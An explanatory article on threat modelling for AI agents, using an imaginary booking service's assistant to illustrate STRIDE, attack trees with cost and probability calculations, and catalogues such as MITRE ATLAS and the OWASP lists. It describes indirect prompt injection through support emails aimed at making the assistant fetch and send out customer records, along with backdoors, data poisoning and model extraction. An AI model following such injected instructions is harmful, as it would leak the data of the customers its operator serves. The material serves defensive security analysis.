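# Attack trees and layered threat models for AI and agentic systems, and how well they capture privacy harms

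## What does a threat model of an AI agent describe?

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who or what could cause harm, and how. Engineers usually write one while designing the system. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools and often lasting memory. Threat modelling is much older than AI agents, and most of its vocabulary applies easily to them, but its standard diagrams fit them less well.

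### A booking business and its assistant

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assessing the risks of agents and applies it to an imaginary small online booking service run by one developer. The developer uses OpenClaw, a real open-source personal assistant, which runs on the developer's workstation with Anthropic's Claude as its model. The developer sends it instructions over the messaging app Telegram, such as to check the latest sign-ups. An email add-on lets it read customers' support messages and answer them on the developer's behalf.

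The assistant can run commands on the computer, browse the web, read and edit files, send messages, and search a long-term memory. It can also use those commands to query the business's database, which holds customers' details, bookings and invoices. The public website, the payment program and the reporting dashboard depend on the same database. A file in the assistant's working folder contains the database password. By default, nothing isolates the assistant's commands from the rest of the machine, and it acts without waiting for a person to confirm.

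### The basic vocabulary

Van hamme and colleagues build on the 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the guide, an asset is anything the organisation values, including intangible things such as its reputation. The booking business's assets include the database, the passwords, the messaging accounts and the assistant's memory. Van hamme and colleagues add the customers, because an intruder who controls the assistant could write to them in the business's name and trick them into revealing their passwords.

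A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that could allow harm. A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through the system, and an attack is a threat that somebody carries out on purpose. The threat source is whoever or whatever causes the event, such as a malicious customer, a competitor, a careless employee, a failing disk or a flood. Accidents deserve more attention with agents than with most software. In one *MATRA* scenario, the developer asks for old unpaid bookings to be cancelled, but the model writes a database command that omits the word "unpaid", and the assistant cancels paid bookings as well.

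Security engineers sort harms by three properties. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can read it. Integrity means nobody alters data or the system's behaviour without authority, and availability means the system works when people need it. A leaked customer list is a loss of confidentiality, the mistaken cancellations are a loss of integrity, and a query heavy enough to stall the website is a loss of availability.

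NIST's guide divides likelihood into the probability that an event begins within a stated period and the probability that it then causes harm. For a deliberate attack, the first probability depends on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. An attack that any customer could carry out may therefore still be unlikely, because customers may not want to attempt it. Impact is the size of the harm. Risk combines likelihood and impact, but the guide prescribes no formula for combining them and warns that risk assessments are often imprecise.

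One common formula multiplies likelihood by impact. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises against this for services at massive scale, where a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. It recommends ranking threats by impact and using likelihood to decide what kind of response to prepare. A business that receives two hundred emails a day would see the same failure about once in fourteen years, so the argument is much weaker there for accidental failures. It still applies to attacks, because an attacker can search for the wording that triggers the failure and send it on the first day.

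### Data flow diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Analysts usually draw the system before they look for threats. A data flow diagram has four kinds of element, paraphrased here from Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements*. A process takes in data and changes it or sends it on. A data store keeps data. An external entity is a person or system outside the owner's direct control. A data flow is the movement of data between any of these. The analyst also draws trust boundaries, which are lines that data or instructions cross when they pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

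In the booking business, the customers and the company that supplies the model are external entities. The assistant, the website and the payment program are processes, and the database, the working folder and the memory are data stores. Every customer email crosses a trust boundary when it enters the system.

Diagrams of working systems grow quickly. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) diagrams a small company's system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports for them. The diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Trust boundaries limit the work by directing attention to the flows that cross them. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, divides the system into eight zones, treats each flow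 between zones as a possible attack path, and assumes that flows inside a zone are secure.

The analyst then goes through the diagram with a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, an acronym for six categories of threat. According to the security firm Bishop Fox, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* pairs each category with the security control that counters it.

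| Category | Meaning | Control | Example in the booking business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A stranger writes as an existing customer |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity | A stranger's text ends up in the assistant's memory |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | Non-repudiation (tying actions to users) | No record shows who prompted a refund |
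| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | One customer receives another's booking details |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability | A heavy query stalls the website |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Authorisation | A customer gets the assistant to run database commands |

### The parts of an agent

A NIST report on attacks against machine learning (2025) describes an agent as software that prompts a model, processes the output (for instance, by calling a function the model has selected), and feeds the result into the next prompt. Suppose a customer emails to ask when a booking starts. The software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the email and perhaps notes from memory. The model outputs a request for a database query. The software runs the query and adds the result to the prompt,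 and the model then produces either a reply or a request for another tool. The model has no direct access to the database, so the query runs with whatever permissions the developer has given the software.

A threat model describes whose text each part of an agent brings in and what that part can do. Instructions come from the software's makers and the user. Retrieved documents, such as emails, web pages and files, may come from anyone. Memory carries text from one session to another, so a sentence from today's email can affect a reply next month. Tools turn the model's output into actions with consequences outside the conversation. The booking assistant works alone, but some agents also exchange messages with other agents, whose requests may deserve more or less trust than a stranger's email.

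### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the model's user and types the text in. In the indirect form, the text is in material that the model reads, and the attacker may never have access to the system. NIST points out that the user is then often the victim. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it.

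A booking customer could do much the same with a support email. This counts as indirect injection because the assistant works for the developer and the customer is a third party. But the distinction between direct and indirect injection is not clear-cut. Outsiders can write to the assistant by email and on Telegram, so Van hamme and colleagues treat direct injection as a primary concern too.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes an injection, which is present whenever the input contains an attacker's instruction, from a successful attack, which requires the model to follow that instruction instead of the user's task. A filter that recognises suspicious emails can therefore score well without identifying which of them would have changed the assistant's behaviour.

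The weakness resembles an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and has no internal mechanism that separates commands from data.

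Developers can label an email as untrusted and train models to give such text less weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that labels and warnings are useful but do not create a hard security boundary. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into misusing them. On that view, the developer of the booking assistant should assume that some injections will work and decide how much the assistant is able to do when one does.

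### Where the older diagrams fit badly

A data flow diagram gives each element one role, but an agent has several. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026) describes an agent as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and says the same agent may be a trusted insider to one process and a potentially malicious outsider to another. The role an analyst chooses affects which threats they consider, because STRIDE assigns different threats to different types of element. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025) had to decide whether their language model was a data store, to which four of the six STRIDE categories apply, or a process, to which all six apply. They chose a process, which added spoofing and elevation of privilege. If an analyst drew the booking assistant's model as a data store, STRIDE would not prompt them to check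 whether a customer could use the model's permissions.

The mismatch depends on what the agent can do. Bishop Fox's simplest example is an agent that looks up travel records in one internal database, makes no decisions and contacts no outside service. Replacing it with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats, so STRIDE alone is enough. The booking assistant needs more than STRIDE because it reads strangers' emails and can run commands.

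An agent's trust boundaries are also harder to place. Ordinary threat models separate data flow, the movement of information, from control flow, the sequence of instructions that a program executes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) treats both as a single "task flow" for agents, because instructions reach an agent as data and data often contains instructions. This undermines the assumption that flows inside a trust zone are safe. Once a customer's email is in the prompt beside the developer's instructions, it has crossed the boundary on the diagram, but it is still untrusted text and can still steer the next database query. The diagram also can't show every path in advance. Ordinary programs follow routes that somebody wrote, but a model that can run commands may open a connection to an outside address that isn't on the diagram.

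Several groups have modified the older STRIDE scheme. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, "A", for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the source code of agent software, leaves out some of STRIDE's threats and splits tampering in two, because an attacker's text can cross one boundary where the software builds the prompt and another where it dispatches commands to tools. Splitting tampering seems more useful to a developer than adding a category, because it identifies where in the software to put a check. The seventh category mainly helps the analyst remember to look for agent-specific attacks.

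Which threats an analysis finds depends partly on its checklist. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods to equivalent diagrams of their email system. The STRIDE-based method, though adapted to AI, found no prompt injection threats. The other two, whose lists of threats include prompt injection, found it in all four processes studied. Since the diagrams were equivalent, the STRIDE-based method missed the threat because of its checklist. All three methods missed excessive agency, the danger of giving a model more freedom to act than its task requires. The study covered only one system, and the researchers themselves judged which findings matched which threats, so it is better evidence that such gaps occur than of how common they are.

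### Three ways to examine the assistant

An attack tree for the booking assistant starts with one bad outcome, such as a malicious customer obtaining other customers' records. The analyst then works backwards to the steps that would cause it. The customer has to steer the model, and the records have to leave the business by some route. A layered threat model starts with how the assistant is built. The analyst considers what could go wrong in each layer, such as the model, the data or the tools, and in the links between layers, even where nobody has yet thought of an attack that ends there.

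Privacy analysis starts from the data subjects, the people the records describe. A customer might mention a disability in a booking request, and the assistant might keep the remark in its memory for years. Somebody might connect two bookings that a person made under different names. Customers may not know that their emails go to an outside company's model. None of this requires an attacker, and much of it could happen while the assistant works as its developer intended. Van hamme and colleagues leave these harms out of their assessment and refer to LINDDUN, a method designed for privacy threats. Nagaraja and Bahsi do the same for the patients in their healthcare system.

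## How does an attack tree work?

Since the 1960s, engineers have drawn fault trees, which trace a machine's failure back to its possible causes. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) applied the same kind of diagram to deliberate attacks, using a safe as his example.

The root, at the top of the tree, is the attacker's goal of opening the safe. Below it are four ways to get there: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Learning the combination divides into finding it written down and getting it from the owner, and the branches keep dividing until the steps are concrete enough to rate. Most branches are alternatives, but eavesdropping requires the attacker both to listen in and to get the owner to say the combination aloud.

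Schneier then gave each bottom step a value. When he marked the steps as possible or impossible, only two attacks on his imaginary safe remained: cutting it open and bribing the owner. When he used prices, the cheapest attack that needed no special equipment was a $20,000 bribe. Suppose the owner's employer gives a raise to the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe now costs $80,000. The cheapest such attack then costs only $60,000, because the attacker can switch to threats. A list of separate threats would not show this effect, which is a good reason to draw the tree.

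His larger tree, for the email encryption program PGP, led to a similar conclusion. Recording a victim's keystrokes was much easier than breaking a PGP key of either common length, even though people worried about key length. The method doesn't guarantee that the analyst has thought of every route. Schneier advises listing all the attacks one can, giving the tree to somebody else, and repeating the process, possibly for months.

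### The kinds of node

An attacker achieves an OR node by achieving any one of its children. An AND node requires all of its children, in any order. A SAND node (short for "sequential AND") requires all of them in a fixed order. A leaf is a step that the analyst rates directly and does not break down further.

Schneier's attack trees had only OR and AND nodes. Other researchers added ordered steps informally, and *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) defined them formally. Its example is an attack on a file server. One route has three steps that only work in order: plant a list of trusted machines, use that trust to run commands as an ordinary user, then exploit a flaw to gain full control. The other route exploits two flaws in the login software, in either order, so it is an AND node.

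A small tree for the booking assistant could look like this. The attacker is a malicious customer.

- Obtain other customers' records (OR)
  - Go through the assistant (SAND)
    - Get the model to fetch the records (OR)
      - *Email*: put instructions in a support email
      - *Web page*: put instructions on a page that the assistant reads
    - Get the records out (OR)
      - *Reply*: have the assistant include them in an email to the customer
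      - *Upload*: have the assistant send them to an outside web address
  - Log in as the developer (AND)
    - *Password*: trick the developer into revealing it
    - *Code*: obtain the one-time code that the login also requires

Only the six leaves are things the attacker does. The labels above them are headings and can't add actions of their own. Bossuat and Kordy (2017), in *Evil Twins*, warn about a tree in which "access laptop" has two children, getting the username and getting the password. The tree leaves out the act of using the laptop, so any calculation on it will too. Published trees are often less precise than that. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, point to one whose nodes include "Database" and "Workstation". Those are objects, so it is unclear what a probability assigned to them would mean.

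### When two drawings mean the same attacks

Two analysts will rarely draw the same tree. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) works out when the difference matters. It defines a tree's meaning as the set of attacks the tree describes, where an attack is a collection of leaves. Each leaf is an attack of one step. An OR node collects all of its children's attacks. An AND node joins one attack from each child, in every possible combination.

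The booking tree describes five attacks. Four go through the assistant, because each of the two ways to fetch the records can be followed by either of the two ways to get them out. The fifth combines the password with the code. A tree drawn differently is equivalent if it produces the same five attacks.

Mauw and Oostdijk also proved that two redrawing rules are enough to turn any tree into any equivalent one. The first merges an AND node into the AND node above it. The second splits a choice inside an AND node, so that "fetch the records, and either reply or upload" becomes "either fetch and reply, or fetch and upload". Repeating these steps flattens every tree into a list of attacks under the root. An analyst can therefore regroup a tree to make it more readable without changing what it describes.

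A collection of leaves can't fully describe an attack with SAND nodes, because it doesn't record the order of the steps. Jhawar and colleagues replace it with a small graph in which some steps follow one another and others run in parallel. They also give a complete list of the ways to redraw a tree without changing its meaning. Unlike the children of an AND node, those of a SAND node can't be reordered, but SAND nodes otherwise merge and split in much the same way. Trees without SAND nodes keep the same equivalences as before.

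Repeated steps are harder to handle. Mauw and Oostdijk let a step occur twice in the same attack. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2012), in *Attack–Defense Trees*, show why this is sometimes right and sometimes wrong with the example of an attacker who must open three doors with one key. The number of doors doesn't affect whether the attack is feasible, but it does affect how long the attack takes. The analyst therefore has to decide what the tree is for before deciding whether two trees are equivalent.

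### Defences in the tree

An attack–defence tree is an attack tree that also shows defences, each attached to the step it hinders. In Kordy and colleagues' version, any node can have a countermeasure, and the countermeasure can have an attack against it. In their example, passwords protect a data centre, but attackers can guess those that are dictionary words. The centre then requires stronger passwords, which employees write on notes that somebody can find.

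In the booking tree, the developer might attach a defence to *Upload* that lets the assistant contact only approved addresses. The customer's counter-attack would be to find an approved address where outsiders can read what the assistant posts. Whether the attack succeeds now depends on both sides' choices. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) defines an event as the pair of choices made by the attacker, who chooses which attack steps to activate, and the defender, who chooses which defence steps to activate.

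### Calculating from the leaves to the root

The values below are invented for the booking tree. Hours are the attacker's total work. The chance of success is the chance that a step works when the customer tries it, and doesn't include how likely a customer is to try. Ease runs from 1 (very hard) to 5 (trivial).

| Leaf | Hours of work | Chance of success | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 8 | 0.3 | 4 |
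| Web page | 20 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Reply | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Upload | 4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Password | 15 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Code | 30 | 0.1 | 2 |

The standard method is the bottom-up algorithm. It finds a node whose children all have values, combines those values by a rule that depends on the type of node and the question being asked, and repeats until the root has a value. The algorithm visits each node once, so even a very large tree takes little time. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) lists most of the rules below. Easiest path is the paper's rule for the least skill an attack needs, with the scale reversed.

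| Question | At OR | At AND | At SAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest attack | Minimum | Sum | Sum |
| Fastest attack, with steps in parallel where possible | Minimum | Maximum | Sum |
| Chance of the likeliest attack | Maximum | Product | Product |
| Easiest path | Maximum | Minimum | Minimum |

In the quickest attack, fetching the records takes 8 hours (the smaller of 8 and 20) and getting them out takes 1, so going through the assistant takes 9 hours. Logging in as the developer takes 15 + 30 = 45 hours. The root's value is the smaller of the two totals, 9 hours.

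The best chance of fetching the records is 0.4 and the best chance of getting them out is 0.6, so the chance of doing both is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The chance for logging in is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The root takes the larger value, 0.24, which is the probability of the most likely attack.

An attack with several steps is only as easy as its hardest step. To find the easiest path, the assistant route therefore gets the lower of 4 and 3, which is 3, and the login route gets the lower of 3 and 2, which is 2. The root takes the score of the easier route, which is 3.

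The cheapest attack uses *Email* and *Reply*, but the most likely one uses *Web page* and *Upload*. A developer who blocked only the cheapest attack would therefore leave the most likely one open.

Analysts who take the maximum at an OR node assume that the attacker picks the most promising option. Oliveira and colleagues note that analysts rely on this assumption without writing it into the tree. The assumption is cautious and often reasonable, but the malicious customer can't see the developer's table and may try the support email because they already have the address.

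The algorithm doesn't work for some sensible questions, such as Mauw and Oostdijk's example, the cost of defending against every attack. The defender can stop one attack by blocking the step that is cheapest to block, so AND would take the minimum. Stopping all the attacks means paying to stop each one, so OR would take the sum. Suppose it costs 10 to stop the model fetching records, 7 to stop replies and 7 to stop uploads. For "fetch, and either reply or upload", the rules give the smaller of 10 and 14, which is 10. For "either fetch and reply, or fetch and upload", they give 7 + 7 = 14. The two drawings describe the same attacks, so at least one answer must be wrong.

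A condition called distributivity rules this out. It requires that combining a step with the better of two options give the same result as combining it with each option and then taking the better result. For instance, adding 8 hours to the shorter of two routes gives the same total as adding 8 hours to both and then choosing the shorter. All the rules for OR and AND in the table meet this condition.

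### One step that serves two branches

The algorithm can also go wrong with rules that meet the condition, if the same step appears in two places. Suppose that stealing the records takes two things, reading the database and sending out what it contains. A customer who gets the assistant to run any command they like (call this *x*) can do both. Otherwise they need one trick to make the assistant query the database (*y*) and another to make it email the result (*z*). The goal is then

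(*x* or *y*) and (*x* or *z*).

Let *x* cost 5 and let *y* and *z* cost 3 each. The algorithm takes the minimum of 5 and 3 in each bracket and adds the results, which gives 6. But *x* alone achieves the goal at a cost of 5. Each OR node passes up only a number, not the step it came from, so the calculation at the AND node cannot account for one step satisfying both brackets.

The same flaw can hide the most important attack in a tree. Kordy and Wideł (2018) analyse the theft of money from a bank account in *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels*. The thief can steal a card and film the victim typing the PIN, or can go through online banking, where one phishing attack yields both the username and the password. The algorithm counts the cost of the phishing twice, so it identifies the card attack as the cheapest, at 165, when the online attack actually costs 140.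 A bank that trusted this result might spend its money protecting cash machines instead of online banking.

For costs and for the probability of the most likely attack, this error makes the system look safer than it is, because counting a step's cost twice can only raise the apparent cost, and multiplying by its probability twice can only lower the apparent probability. For example, if *x* works half the time and *y* and *z* work less often, the algorithm returns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although *x* alone succeeds with probability 0.5.

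Counting a repeated step twice is an error if the attacker needs to perform it only once, but correct if they must perform it each time. In *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) describe an intruder who can use a forged badge at a turnstile and again at an office door. If one badge works at both, the cheapest attack costs $100. If the door requires a new badge, it costs $110, which is what the bottom-up algorithm returns. Both kinds of repetition can occur in one tree. In Bossuat and Kordy's example, a student steals an exam and its solutions from a teacher's laptop. The algorithm gives a total of 210 minutes because it counts the 45 minutes for getting into the laptop twice. The student needs to get in only once, which reduces the total to 165 minutes, but must still save two separate files, so that step is correctly counted twice.

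For an AI agent, the analyst has to decide this case by case. One injected email may be enough to make the assistant fetch and send the records if it does both in the same run. If the records have to wait in memory until a later session, the customer may need a second email, and the model may not follow that one even if it followed the first.

Maximum–minimum rules avoid the problem. If *x* has an ease of 3, *y* has 4 and *z* has 2, the brackets come to 4 and 3, and the smaller is 3. That is correct, because *x* alone rates 3, while *y* and *z* together rate 2.

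The main reason is that repeating a value doesn't change a maximum or a minimum. The minimum of 3 and 3 is 3, whereas 5 + 5 is 10. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the algorithm is exact on trees with shared steps if the rules have this property and if adding an unnecessary step to an attack never improves its value. To show why the second condition matters, they use a rule that looks for the most challenging attack by taking the maximum at both kinds of node. For the goal "*a*, or both *a* and *b*", where *a* rates 1 and *b* rates 2, the rule returns 2, although *a* alone is enough.

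### How hard the exact answer is

For sums and products, an exact method has to track which steps an attack has already used. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues do this with a binary decision diagram, which turns the tree into a series of yes-or-no questions about its leaves. In the example above, the first question is whether the attacker does *x*. If so, the attacker achieves the goal at a cost of 5. If not, the attacker must do *y* and then *z*, at a cost of 6, so the minimum cost is 5. Each step appears at most once on any path through the diagram, so no path counts its cost twice.

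In the worst case, the diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of leaves, and even finding the best order for the questions is a hard problem. The difficulty extends beyond this method, since the same paper proves that finding a smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, even with only AND and OR nodes. No known method is fast for every problem in that class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

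In practice, attack trees are often small, and the analyst can separately calculate any part that shares no steps with the rest. A computer can check all 4,096 combinations of steps in a tree with 12 leaves, but a tree with 40 leaves has about a trillion. The booking example is small enough to check this way, so for a tree of its size there is no good reason to use the bottom-up algorithm where it gives the wrong answer.

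Trees that have both shared steps and SAND nodes are harder still, because a decision diagram doesn't record order. In 2022, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left finding a general, efficient algorithm for them as an open problem. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg have since put the competing readings of ordinary trees into one framework. In the badge example, the bottom-up reading passes two prices to the top node, $30 for the turnstile and $80 for the door. The reading with a reusable badge passes four, which are the costs of neither, each one alone, and both together ($100). The extra figures make the answer exact, but their number doubles with each additional branch. The framework therefore explains why exact answers are hard to compute, but doesn't make them easier to compute.

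### What maximum and minimum leave out

Maximum–minimum rules are fast and unaffected by repetition, but they are a poor fit for probabilities because they ignore how many routes and steps there are.

Suppose an attacker has five independent routes to a goal, each with a 0.3 chance of success, and tries them all. The chance that every route fails is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the attacker succeeds with a probability of about 0.83. Taking the maximum of the five probabilities gives only 0.3. If a defender closed four of the routes, the attacker's chance would fall from 0.83 to 0.3, but the maximum would still be 0.3.

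At AND nodes, by contrast, taking the minimum overstates the probability of success. If an attack needs five independent steps that each succeed with probability 0.8, they all succeed with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The minimum is 0.8 however many such steps there are.

These figures depend on independence, which real attacks often lack. Five wordings of the same injected instruction, sent to the same model, may well succeed or fail together. At the extreme, a single factor such as the attacker's skill might determine every outcome, so that anyone able to do a hard step can do every easier one. Five routes at 0.3 would then be open to the same 30% of attackers, and the maximum would be exactly right. The same goes for the minimum. The maximum and minimum rules therefore suit ratings of ease or skill, because the skill an attacker needs doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

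The booking tree shows how much the answers can differ. The single attack most likely to succeed has a 0.24 chance. If the steps are independent and the customer tries everything, the chance that some attack works is 0.47. That calculation still multiplies at AND nodes, but at OR nodes it adds the two chances and subtracts the chance that both succeed. Maximum–minimum rules applied to the same probabilities give 0.40. These rules understate the attacker's chance at OR nodes and overstate it at AND and SAND nodes, and the result is close to 0.47 only because the two errors happen to nearly cancel in this tree.

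## Which known attacks on models, data and agents go into the tree?

Someone has to identify the booking tree's leaves before doing the calculations on it, and a developer who has never heard of memory poisoning is unlikely to think of it. Several organisations publish catalogues of attacks on AI systems, which an analyst can search for steps to add to the tree. The catalogues differ in what they count as an entry, so only some entries fit into a tree unchanged.

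### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public knowledge base from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Each column of its main matrix is a tactic, which is something an attacker wants to achieve on the way to a goal, such as initial access, persistence or exfiltration (moving data out of a system to someone who should not have it). The column lists techniques for achieving that tactic, such as "Discover AI Model Family" under Discovery. ATLAS also contains mitigations and case studies, but techniques are the easiest entries to turn into leaves because most are things an attacker does.

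In September 2025 the matrix had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). It had grown to 16 tactics and 101 techniques in the data file dated 27 May 2026 (MITRE, 2026). MITRE now releases updates monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), so a threat model should record which version its analyst used.

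Many of the newer techniques concern agents. Some came from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and had already collected attacks in its own matrix. The other contributors that Cunningham and Dotter thank are mostly banks, security firms and large technology companies. ATLAS is probably better at covering the attacks those organisations see than attacks on a business with one developer.

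Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means somebody has shown it working against a realistic system, for example in a security exercise. "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident.

ATLAS complements an older MITRE catalogue, ATT&CK, which covers conventional intrusions. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A tree for an AI system usually needs both catalogues. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* points out that an attack on a model often requires a conventional attack first, as when an intruder steals the model file through a weakness in a network service. In the booking tree, the whole branch for logging in as the developer consists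 of conventional attacks.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for short lists of the most important security risks in web applications. It has made similar lists for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and for agents. The table below uses OWASP's numbering, and entries in the same row don't correspond to each other.

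| No. | Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025 edition) | Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Supply chain | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Improper output handling | Unexpected code execution |
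| 6 | Excessive agency | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | System prompt leakage | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Misinformation | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Unbounded consumption | Rogue agents |

An earlier OWASP document, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* (February 2025), describes a wider set of 15 threats to agents and gives mitigations for them. The later top ten has no separate entry for a few of these threats, such as sending human reviewers so many approval requests that they stop reading them, or leaving too poor a record to show which agent did what. OWASP also has a separate guide for multi-agent systems.

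These lists are useful for checking whether an analysis has skipped a subject, but they mix attacks, such as prompt injection, with design weaknesses, such as excessive agency, and harms that need no attacker, such as misinformation. Adding "excessive agency" to the booking tree as a leaf would repeat the mistake that Oliveira and colleagues found in the tree with a node called "Database", because neither is an action an attacker can take. The entry is still a reason to give *Upload* a higher chance of success if the assistant is allowed to contact any address.

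### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of research on attacks against machine learning. According to slides by Vassilev, its lead author, more than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared between 2021 and July 2024. The latest final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. For predictive systems, the main classes in NIST's summary are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter accepts it. Generative systems have a fourth class, misuse, in which somebody gets a model to help with something its makers meant to prevent.

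The taxonomy also sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Capabilities and knowledge are especially useful for rating leaves. Some attacks require access to the model's internal parameters (its weights), while others require only the ability to send it questions. A booking customer can send questions but can't access the weights, which rules out the first kind of attack.

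NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, which is open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks on them. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", so a search for "AI" may miss it.

### Attacks on the model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so the model behaves normally in tests and misbehaves when the attacker chooses. To install one, the attacker must influence the model's training or replace the model with an altered copy. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a benchmark with eight ways of installing or using backdoors, including one that hijacks the model's written reasoning. It also reviews an attack that works on individual neurons and survives training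 to follow human preferences, so developers can't assume that later safety training has removed a backdoor.

For the booking business, the attacker would have to corrupt Anthropic's training process or data, which is far more work than writing an email. The branch would matter more if the developer switched to a model downloaded from a public website, because anyone can upload an altered copy there.

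Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. According to a copy of ATLAS's data kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, the attacker queries the model repeatedly and trains a second model to reproduce its outputs. This requires access to the model and enough money for the queries. The attacker can then use the copy in place of the original and rehearse other attacks on it unnoticed.

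A malicious customer has little use for model extraction, because they can rent the same model from Anthropic, install the same open-source assistant, and rehearse their attack on a near-identical system. The developer can therefore leave extraction out of this tree, although Anthropic would surely include it in its own.

### Attacks on data

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data to change the resulting model. According to *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), attackers can falsify the data at its source or in storage, and can aim at particular behaviours or corrupt the model at random. They need write access to something the model will learn from, and publishing a web page may be enough. Poisoning is one way to install a backdoor, so it belongs below the backdoor in a tree.

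The other three attacks on data try to learn something from a trained model, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A particular record, and the model's response to it | A judgement on whether the record was in the training data |
| Model inversion | Many responses, ideally with confidence scores, or the weights | An approximation of the data behind an output, such as a typical face for a name |
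| Training-data extraction | Many responses, and some way to recognise memorised text | Actual passages from the training data |

Membership inference works because models tend to fit their training data better than new data. If a model predicts a record unusually well, that is some evidence that the record was in its training data. Membership can be sensitive even though the attacker already has the record. For example, if a model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

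The strength of that evidence depends on what share of the attacker's candidates were in the data. For example, a hypothetical test might flag 80% of the records that were in the data and 20% of those that were not. If half of the candidates were in the data, a flag is right 80% of the time. If only one in a hundred was, a flag is right about 4% of the time, because most flags now come from the much larger group that was not in the data. An analyst therefore can't copy a published success rate directly into a leaf of the tree.

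NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies both model extraction and membership inference as privacy attacks. That makes sense if a privacy attack is any attack that exposes confidential information. But model extraction harms the company that owns the model, while membership inference harms the people in the data. An analyst who covers "privacy attacks" from the taxonomy may therefore protect a trade secret without protecting anyone's personal information.

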